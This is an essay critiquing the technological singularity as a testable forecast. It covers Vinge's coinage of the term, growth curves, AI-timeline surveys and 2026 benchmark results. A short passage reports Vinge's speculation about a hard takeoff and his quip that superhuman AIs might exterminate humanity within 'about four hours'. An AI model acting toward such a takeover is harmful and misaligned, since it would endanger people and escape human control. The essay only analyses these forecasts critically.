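# Critiques of the technological singularity as a forecast

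## Where the word "singularity" comes from and what it means

The technological singularity, which most writers shorten to the Singularity, is a predicted point at which technological change outpaces human understanding or control. In most versions, machines more intelligent than people bring it about. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this sense in 1982 and 1983. Some later writers predicted dates for it, and some drew curves through past data that seemed to point to a date. Critics have answered that the curves will flatten, that economic statistics show no sign of such a break, or, as the novelist Bruce Sterling argued in 2004, that the idea depends on terms nobody has defined. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, both claimed that the Singularity had arrived. There is no agreed measurement that could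 settle whether they were right, partly because of the word itself.

### Two borrowed senses

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable answer. For example, 1/x is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but it has no value when x is 0. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* traces the physical sense of the word to this mathematical one: models of a black hole squeeze all its mass into a vanishingly small volume, and the gravitational attraction near that volume approaches infinity.

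Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, a chapter from Stewart Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now*, distinguishes two parts of a black hole that people often confuse. The event horizon is the boundary from behind which no light escapes, and the singularity is at the centre. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking's statement that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Physicists commonly interpret the infinity in their equations at that point as a sign that the equations no longer hold there, not that something infinite exists.

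Applied to history, a singularity in the mathematical sense is a particular time at which an equation sends some measured quantity to infinity. In the black-hole sense, it is a limit on how far an observer can see, which requires no such quantity or equation. Vinge mostly meant the second, though the word makes many readers picture a line on a graph turning vertical.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

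In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician, who had done early work on game theory and computing. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

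The only record of the conversation is one sentence by Ulam. He gave no date for the conversation and did not put the words in quotation marks, although he quoted von Neumann directly in the sentence before, so the word "singularity" may be von Neumann's or Ulam's. The phrase was already in the first draft, which Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957 and which the two discussed in letters (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

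"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Some functions grow without limit as they near a singular point. Near an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value over and over, however close one looks, so it follows no trend. Ulam may have meant "essential" only in its everyday sense, but on the next page he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known, and it cannot pass through a singularity. Together, the two remarks suggest a failure of extrapolation more than a quantity growing to infinity.

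Ulam called most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had looked at history too exclusively as a rational game.

Vinge first used the word on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview published by Lightspeed, he recalled observing that human-level AI would shake the world, but that what came after superhuman AI would be unintelligible. He said a time traveller could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. He thought of a black hole because only a few types of information can come out of one. In a 1995 *Wired* passage kept in Elon University's records of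 early predictions, he gave much the same reason, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

The roboticist Hans Moravec objected to the word at once. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 conversation in which Vinge described meeting Moravec at the conference, which he placed at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec agreed with everything except the name. He said the transition would be smooth and perfectly clear to somebody taking part, and that he intended "to ride that curve". The objection is a good one, because a black hole's horizon also hides what lies behind it only from those who stay outside. Vinge conceded that unintelligibility might become a moot point if people grew more intelligent along the way, so anyone who calls the future "unknowable" needs to specify for whom.

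The idea reached print in January 1983, in a column by Vinge for the magazine *Omni*. This is the earliest use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, whose editors are still asking readers for an older one. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between.

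The word dates from 1982 in speech and 1983 in print, but the year 1984 also circulates. That date comes from *Bruce Sterling*, Stewart Brand's summary of the talk in which Sterling attacked the idea. Brand (2004) wrote that Vinge had introduced the concept in 1984, and gave no source. Later in the summary, which appears in full beside the recording of the talk, Sterling's *The Singularity* (2004), Brand correctly wrote that Vinge published the idea in the "early 1980s". Vinge's novel *The Peace War* came out in 1984, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008). It is the first of three stories, written between 1984 and 1986, through which Brand introduced Vinge's use of the metaphor in the book chapter kept by the Long Now Foundation. Brand may have taken his date from these stories, but that is a guess.

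Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann had meant something else. In a 2001 passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he granted that both of them expected a situation nobody could know in advance, but he said they differed on the cause. Von Neumann had talked about technological progress becoming very advanced, whereas Vinge's fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". This puts Vinge close to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which gave 2005 to 2030 as the window for superhuman intelligence, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress". In 2008 he went further, telling Orban that unless something smarter than human beings appears,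 progress too fast for people to understand probably will not happen.

Different evidence therefore bears on the two ideas. A century of bewildering invention by unaided human engineers would support the sentence in Ulam's memoir and count against Vinge's idea. If a machine became more intelligent than everyone alive and daily life then carried on much as before, the cause Vinge described would have occurred without the consequence he predicted.

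### Three kinds of growth

Arguments about accelerating change usually come with a rising curve, and the kind of curve matters. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per unit of time, like a deposit earning a fixed rate of interest. It becomes very large but never reaches infinity at a finite date. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. One kind, hyperbolic growth, reaches infinity at a finite date, as 1/(T − t) does when the time t reaches T. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, like the number of bacteria filling a dish.

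The table shows an invented quantity for each path. All three start at 100 and at first grow by about 1 per cent a year. The exponential is 100 × 1.01^t, the hyperbola is 10,000/(100 − t), and the logistic curve is 1,000/(1 + 9e^(−t/90)), with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 111 | 110 |
| 20 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
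| 50 | 164 | 200 | 162 |
| 90 | 245 | 1,000 | 232 |
| 99 | 268 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 270 | none | 252 |
| 200 | 732 | none | 506 |
| 500 | 14,477 | none | 966 |

Over the first twenty years the three columns differ by less than 3 per cent, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. By year 50 the hyperbola is clearly above the other two. The exponential and the logistic curve stay close for much longer, and an observer in year 50 would have little evidence for choosing between them, even though only the logistic curve has a ceiling.

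Only the hyperbola grows without limit by a fixed date, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … gets ever closer to 100 but never passes it, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before year 100. The exponential takes about 70 years for every doubling, so an unlimited number would take forever. The logistic curve has room for little more than three doublings below its ceiling.

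An exponential gives a date only if someone chooses a level for it to reach. This exponential passes 1,000 after about 231 years, but its behavior doesn't change at that point, and whoever chose the level has to explain why 1,000 matters and 900 does not. The logistic curve does have a special point, around year 198, when it climbs fastest, but it then slows down. The equation fitted to a hyperbola gives a date without anyone having to choose a level, which explains much of the hyperbola's appeal.

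That date is somewhat suspect. No population, economy or computer can be infinitely large, and in year 101 the formula above gives minus 10,000. So even if a hyperbola fits the past perfectly, growth must leave the curve before year 100, and the curve doesn't show what will happen instead. There could be a radical transformation, or growth could simply level off. Vinge, who had taught mathematics, told Lightspeed that he was very cautious about mathematical models of the future, because people keep using unworkable ones when "they give such definite answers". His 1993 essay uses the phrase "exponential runaway", but an exponential has no mathematical singularity.

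### What a testable forecast needs

Evidence can count against a forecast only if the forecast includes a measurable quantity, a threshold and a date by which the quantity must cross it. The forecast also needs a mechanism, or an explanation of why the change should happen, and some signs of failure specified in advance.

Ulam's memoir contains a small forecast that meets most of this standard. Around 1930 von Neumann was one of several dozen junior lecturers in Germany, most of whom expected to become professors soon. He calculated that there would be about three appointments in the next three years for 40 candidates. The forecast gives a quantity (the number of appointments), a level (three) and a deadline (three years). It also has a clear mechanism, since German universities had hardly any vacancies. In Ulam's account, von Neumann didn't say what would prove him wrong, but ten new professors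 by 1933 would have shown that his estimate was far too low.

A mechanism is useful even when a forecast already has a date and a number. Without a mechanism, the forecast can come true by luck, and there is nothing to check until the deadline. If a forecaster says that faster hardware will lead to intelligent machines, others can check in the meantime whether the hardware gets faster and whether the machines improve as it does. Naming signs of failure in advance stops the forecaster from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was what he had meant. Vinge told Lightspeed that anyone with an idea about the future should also work out a plausible scenario in which it does not come about, and in 2007 he gave a talk on how the Singularity might fail to happen.

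The sentence about von Neumann's "essential singularity" meets almost none of these conditions. It mentions accelerating technology but gives no measure of technology, no level and no date. The *Omni* column does better because it names a mechanism, superhuman intelligence. Its only stated timing is "soon", but the remark about stories set more than a century ahead implies an outer limit of about 2083, if there is no nuclear war.

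Critics often confuse two faults in forecasts, unfalsifiability and underspecification. An unfalsifiable claim is compatible with every possible observation. An underspecified forecast leaves open what is measured, what level counts, or by when, so people can read the same facts as evidence for or against it. The forecaster can fix the second fault by filling in the gaps. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an example of underspecification from *The New Yorker* in 2011: computers had won at tic-tac-toe, then checkers, then chess, then the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and so the moment when AI equals or exceeds humankind "gets closer all the time". A sceptic could take the same victories as proof that a machine can win at *Jeopardy!* and still be unable to run a household. Neither reading is wrong, because nobody had said which tasks would count, or how many.

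Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the technology industry, made a more serious criticism in his book *You Are Not a Gadget*. He compared waiting for the Singularity with waiting for the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. In either case, he wrote, "the rest of us would never know if you had been right". The criticism is fair if the Singularity means only a period about which nobody can know anything, because that claim is compatible with whatever happens then, but it is not fair to the claim that superhuman intelligence will exist by 2030. People may disagree about how to recognise such an intelligence, but that only shows that the claim needs to be specified more fully.

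"It will happen some day" is unfalsifiable. The event would prove the claim true if it occurred, but nothing can prove it false, because there are always more days on which the event could still happen. Adding a deadline makes the forecast falsifiable, since the deadline can pass without the event. But a forecaster who moves the date each time it passes is back to saying "some day", however precise each date is.

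## Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030

In March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vernor Vinge presented an essay that put dates on the idea he had raised in *Omni* ten years earlier. He wrote in the abstract that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also mentioned a complaint from the writer and journalist Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. To avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge gave actual years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

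The essay therefore has two deadlines, March 2023 (thirty years after the symposium) and the end of 2030 (when the window closes). Vinge referred back to the window in later talks and articles, so it is fairer to hold him to the later date. But "I'll be surprised" doesn't specify a probability, since someone who gives an event a 75 per cent chance and someone who gives it 99 per cent could both say it.

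### Four routes that mostly depend on hardware

Vinge listed four ways of reaching superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as one superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought that enhancing people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in the human brain. The Internet was improving so quickly that he thought it might produce superhuman intelligence first.

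In the notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) called the breadth of research into routes to superhuman intelligence one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. The argument works if the four routes are independent. If each had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030, the chance that at least one would succeed would then be 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent. But Vinge wrote in 1993 that every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware. If hardware stopped improving, all three of those routes would be blocked, so 76 per cent is too high.

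Vinge also based his thirty-year estimate largely on hardware progress, which he wrote had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. How long this trend had to continue depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

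These estimates give very different dates. If computers double in power every 18 months, a rate chosen only for illustration, a thousandfold increase from 1992 takes 15 years, until 2007, and a ten-billionfold increase takes 50, until 2042. Moravec's range runs from 2002 to 2032, so even under the majority view the hardware could arrive after 2030, the end of Vinge's forecast period. Vinge also expected the software to come later than the hardware. He thought that writing it would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably not appear until computers were substantially more powerful than the brain.

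The step from hardware to intelligence is the weakest part of the argument. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress by "grind", which takes only money and hard work, from progress by insight, which needs new ideas. Project managers can often predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Armstrong and Sotala accept an argument from computing power to AI only if the forecaster has shown that no new insights are necessary. Vinge hadn't shown this, and his remark about false starts suggests he didn't believe it.

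Vinge later warned others against the same kind of reasoning. In his notes for a talk to computer professionals, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), his first piece of advice was "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated." He recommended preparing several scenarios and watching for signs of each. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), describing the Singularity as what you get by taking exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge replied with *Signs of the singularity* (2008) in the same issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He conceded that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment, and claimed only that some trends raise the possibility of a Singularity. That is a much weaker claim than a window of dates, yet in the same article he stood by 2030, provided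 that no great catastrophe came first.

### A sudden event with early symptoms

Vinge expected the Singularity to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. In the 1993 essay he wrote that the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might have thought they were only adjusting some parameters. By 2008 he had a more definite picture. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reprints, one experiment by a research group finally works, and the result transforms the world within hours. When someone asked him in 2007 how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it around, he answered "About four hours", according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

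Vinge supported the idea of a takeover within hours with two analogies, both weak. The first was Slammer, a computer worm known for spreading extremely fast, but a worm only copies finished code onto existing machines. The second was the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than evolution had. This is a good example of a large change in speed, but it took far longer than hours.

Vinge allowed that the transition could be sudden or gradual. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", lasting perhaps less than 100 hours and without obvious warning, from a "soft takeoff" that takes years. He noted that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. In 2010 he said that the Cambrian Explosion, when many complex forms of life appeared over millions of years, might be a better comparison for the singularity than the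 rise of humans. He now imagined a similar variety of minds appearing over decades.

The 1993 essay also describes symptoms that should appear beforehand. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Ideas would also spread faster. When Vinge began writing, he could easily think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed closer to eighteen months, though he admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age.

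These symptoms are weak evidence by themselves. Machines could take over many skilled jobs without reaching superhuman intelligence, and Vinge did not say what share of jobs would distinguish the two cases. The eighteen-month figure is more specific, but it is one novelist's impression of his own work, so nobody else could repeat the measurement.

### What failure would look like

The most specific test in Vinge's essay is his description of what would happen if he were wrong. He allowed that some philosophers' arguments against machine minds might be correct, or that neurons might be as powerful as the more pessimistic group at the 1992 workshop suspected. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would own some very powerful machines, but nothing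 would ever "wake up", and the intellectual runaway would never start.

Vinge's prediction about hardware could have proved wrong, but it held up. According to his 2008 article, Moravec had projected in 1988 that hardware able to support roughly human performance would be available by 2010. In 2010 Vinge noted that computers had reached petaflops, or a million billion calculations a second, and still seemed to be on Moravec's projected path. This was Vinge's own reading of the evidence. It also shows only that a lack of computing power did not become an obstacle, since a computer can be powerful enough for a mind without anybody knowing how to program one.

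"Waking up" is much harder to test. In the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description of what mattered in it. They wrote that no machine came close to passing. Chatbots now describe photographs on request, but people still argue about whether any machine is conscious. If Vinge's forecast required consciousness, it might never be possible to score. "Awake" is better read as a colourful word for general ability. This reading also fits his other routes, where the superhuman entity includes people who are already awake.

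In 2005 Vinge suggested another way the Singularity could fail, with a formula he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the formula, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware makes software better by three units, the next thousandfold adds only three more. Exponential growth in hardware would then bring only linear progress in what computers can do. The formula could be tested if there were an agreed unit of software effectiveness, but Vinge did not propose one.

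Vinge gave his fullest account of how the Singularity might fail to happen in a talk for the Long Now Foundation in February 2007. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ageing enthusiasts in old people's homes are asking, by 2040, where the Singularity is. In this scenario, large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers stop demanding faster chips because nobody can use them, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's Law then fails even though no physical limit is in sight, and materials research suffers because scientists lack new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stagnate.

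The order of events distinguishes this scenario from one in which chips stop improving because engineers have reached the limits of physics, even though customers still want faster ones. Vinge also described three possible long-term futures without a Singularity. In one, nuclear powers return to confrontation and eventually destroy civilisation. In another, the population settles at about three billion and enjoys a long golden age. In the third, which he thought the most plausible, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

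The charge that Vinge's forecast is unfalsifiable is wrong about the 1993 version, because he named a deadline, the trend behind his estimate and some signs that would show the forecast was failing. However, he also often made a looser claim, that the Singularity is the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome. No single course of events could show this claim to be wrong, because the most likely non-catastrophic outcome may still be unlikely to happen. Suppose catastrophe has a 40 per cent chance, the Singularity has a 25 per cent chance, and three other futures share the remaining 35 per cent, with at most 15 per cent each. The Singularity is then the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but there is a 75 per cent chance that it won't happen.

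Vinge also gave a version with no date in his 1995 *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary*. He called his claim "very narrow" and said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, they will probably soon make smarter ones. This would be false if machines reached the human level and then stayed there for decades, but it can't be proved false before they reach that level. His 2008 article loosened the forecast further. It listed five scenarios, with networks of people and computers separate from networks of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. He thought that if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being, there might be no explicit evidence of it, and people could keep arguing about whether the Singularity had happened. By 2031, a defender could use that scenario to claim that Vinge had been right.

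### Is AI always thirty years away?

Platt's complaint can be tested by comparing forecasts made in different decades. If forecasters always put AI thirty years ahead, the time between each forecast and its predicted date should stay roughly the same. If they all predict the same date, that time should shrink by one year every year.

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). This cluster is closer to twenty years than thirty, and almost two-thirds of the dated predictions lie outside it.

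The midpoint rule is unfair to forecasters like Vinge. It reduces his 2005–2030 window to 2017, which was 24 years away in 1993 and falls inside the popular range. It would also count him as wrong from 2018, when his window still had 13 years left.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its author had chosen an earlier date. Their data gave little support to the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

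Their best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, traced it to a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. In a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) agreed that he had coded the data one way and that its meaning was then misunderstood. The two percentages above are therefore unreliable for comparing the groups, but their total, 34 out of 95 predictions, should still be correct because it doesn't depend on the labels.

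AI Impacts edited and reanalysed the dataset. In the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median prediction made human-level AI less likely than not in 2033 and more likely than not in 2037. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a prediction and how many years ahead it placed human-level AI. If everyone had been predicting the same date, the correlation would have been strongly negative, so this result favours Platt's claim. But most of the predictions were only a decade or two old, too short a period to show much about "always".

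The oldest predictions do not fit his complaint, because all six made before 1980 gave a shorter time than the median of 30 years. AI Impacts (2015) put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6 per cent, the same as six coin tosses all coming up heads. Early forecasters may have been more optimistic, although the respondents to a larger early survey were not.

People who volunteer a date in public are also an unusual group. AI Impacts found that surveys give median dates about a decade later than public statements do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, many more than Armstrong and Sotala had, and lists 19 surveys going back to 1972.

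Recent surveys fit the complaint less well. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The expected wait thus fell from 38 years to 24 in a single year. Vinge's own forecast is also a poor example of a receding date. When friends asked him in 2010 whether the world was on schedule, he gave them the same window as in 1993. Had he kept AI thirty years away, he would have been predicting 2040 by then.

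### The forecast in October 2026

Vinge's forecast has not yet failed, because a little over four years of his window remain. His original thirty years ended in March 2023. Seven months later, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so they did not think this had already happened. Nothing since then has transformed the world in a matter of hours. If Sam Altman and Elon Musk were right in July 2026 that the Singularity had arrived, it was a soft takeoff whose beginning is disputed.

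Scoring the forecast further requires a threshold for "greater than human", and Vinge used several. In 1993 he called a mind that works like a human one, only much faster, "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, which he illustrated by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce even one human insight. His 2007 notes set the highest standard, creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". An AI system that did a week of an expert's work in an hour might meet the weak standard and fail the other two.

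Test scores do not settle whether Vinge's forecast has come true. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. Very few mathematicians could come close to that score, so in this field the model is superhuman by most people's standards. But Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He didn't conclude that the Singularity had arrived, so top marks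 on a test cannot have been his threshold.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to ordinary adaptability, using interactive puzzles that people can solve and AI systems have found difficult. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published that September, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. It seems right not to claim that, because people can solve every environment in the test, so even a perfect score shows only that a machine has caught up with them on these puzzles.

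Forecasters disagree about the date partly because they are forecasting different things. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the first general AI system. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100, and the dates in the table assume this happens.

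| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |

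Only the easiest event in the table has a median date inside Vinge's window. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the two events are 69 years apart in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Changing the wording made a bigger difference than any disagreement between the groups in the table. These dates may also be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

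Some forecasts are ambiguous even when they name a standard. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of dated claims, includes Anthropic's expectation that AI systems will match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. A commenter on jessicata's original post pointed out that this could mean making discoveries worthy of the prize, which take years, or only doing what a prizewinner can do in a few hours or days.

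The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted in 2008 that true AI would arrive before 2030, said it would require a machine to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. These abilities are a minimum for human-level intelligence, so having them wouldn't show that a machine had gone beyond it. Vinge's own 2007 definition gives the clearest test of his forecast. By that standard, he was wrong if the best people still outperform every machine or enhanced human in even one intellectual field at the end of 2030.

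## The competing meanings of "the Singularity"

Vinge's 2030 deadline applies only to the Singularity as he defined it, and other writers soon used the word differently. In Marc Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction*, which the magazine *Analog* printed in 1989, a character explains that the Singularity will come "when the rate of change of technology is very great". The passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, credits Vinge with the idea but leaves out superhuman intelligence, which he gave as the cause. Without that cause, the definition is closer to the sentence in Ulam's memoir.

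### The Spike, the nerds and the Singularitarians

The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the event "the Spike" in his 1997 book of that name, after the shape of an exponential curve on a graph of progress against time. He expected it around 2050, or perhaps 2030, and a year later he moved the early date to 2020. Broderick (2012) later found the idea of accelerating change in magazines much older than the term "Singularity". Robert Heinlein had drawn a "curve of human achievement" in *Galaxy* in February 1952, with four possible trend lines extending from it, and G. Harry Stine wrote on the theme in *Analog* in 1961.

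"Spike" suggests a place on the curve where something changes, but an exponential has no such place. On a chart of 1 per cent annual growth over a century, the line reaches 61 per cent of its final height by the halfway point. Over a thousand years, it reaches only 0.7 per cent by halfway, and nearly all the rise comes at the right-hand edge. The apparent position of the spike therefore depends on the length of the chart. Broderick did not rely much on the shape, however. In 1998 he wrote that Vinge meant only a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies, so he defined the event as a failure of foresight even though his name for it describes acceleration.

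Brad Templeton (2004) wanted a different word altogether. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, he argued that history would follow a continuous path and that no one could name the second when the Singularity happened. He compared it with the origin of language, which can't be dated to a moment either. Brian Atkins replied in the comments that a fast enough takeoff would have a date, and that people might look back on "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed", a figure he meant as an illustration.

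The best-known insult to the Singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", is spoken by a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Shalizi (1999) used the phrase in the title of his review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. He could not decide whether the book's protagonist was the saviour of the human race or its biggest mass murderer, which is a reason to be careful about taking the characters' opinions for MacLeod's. Later writers nonetheless quote the line as MacLeod's own verdict, usually as "the rapture *of* the nerds". MacLeod may not have invented it, since the novelist Charles Stross recalled in an online discussion that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, but could not remember where (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*). Others developed the comparison with religious end-times into a serious argument, but the taunt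 alone gives no reason to think that any particular forecast is wrong.

Believers in the Singularity have also called themselves "Singularitarians", a word with several meanings. In 1991 Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus and belonged to a group of technology enthusiasts called the Extropians, defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring the event about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set out *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, had already printed T-shirts reading "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date and not a prediction. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the word to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Only the belief in the first definition can turn out false, so when 2005 passed, Yudkowsky had missed a target but had not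 made a failed forecast.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky himself complained about the confusion in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had co-founded when it had a different name. He divided believers into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim."

The first school is accelerating change. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in the past, but should expect more because technological progress speeds up further progress. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil as an advocate. Kurzweil used such curves to date the Singularity to about 2045.

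The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, starts from the fact that humans have been the most intelligent creatures on the planet for a hundred thousand years. It holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, the future will be absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent as that mind.

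The intelligence-explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned I. J. Good and himself, focuses on a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence speeds up the next improvement. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one other on average, so improvements multiply as in a nuclear chain reaction until they reach physical limits.

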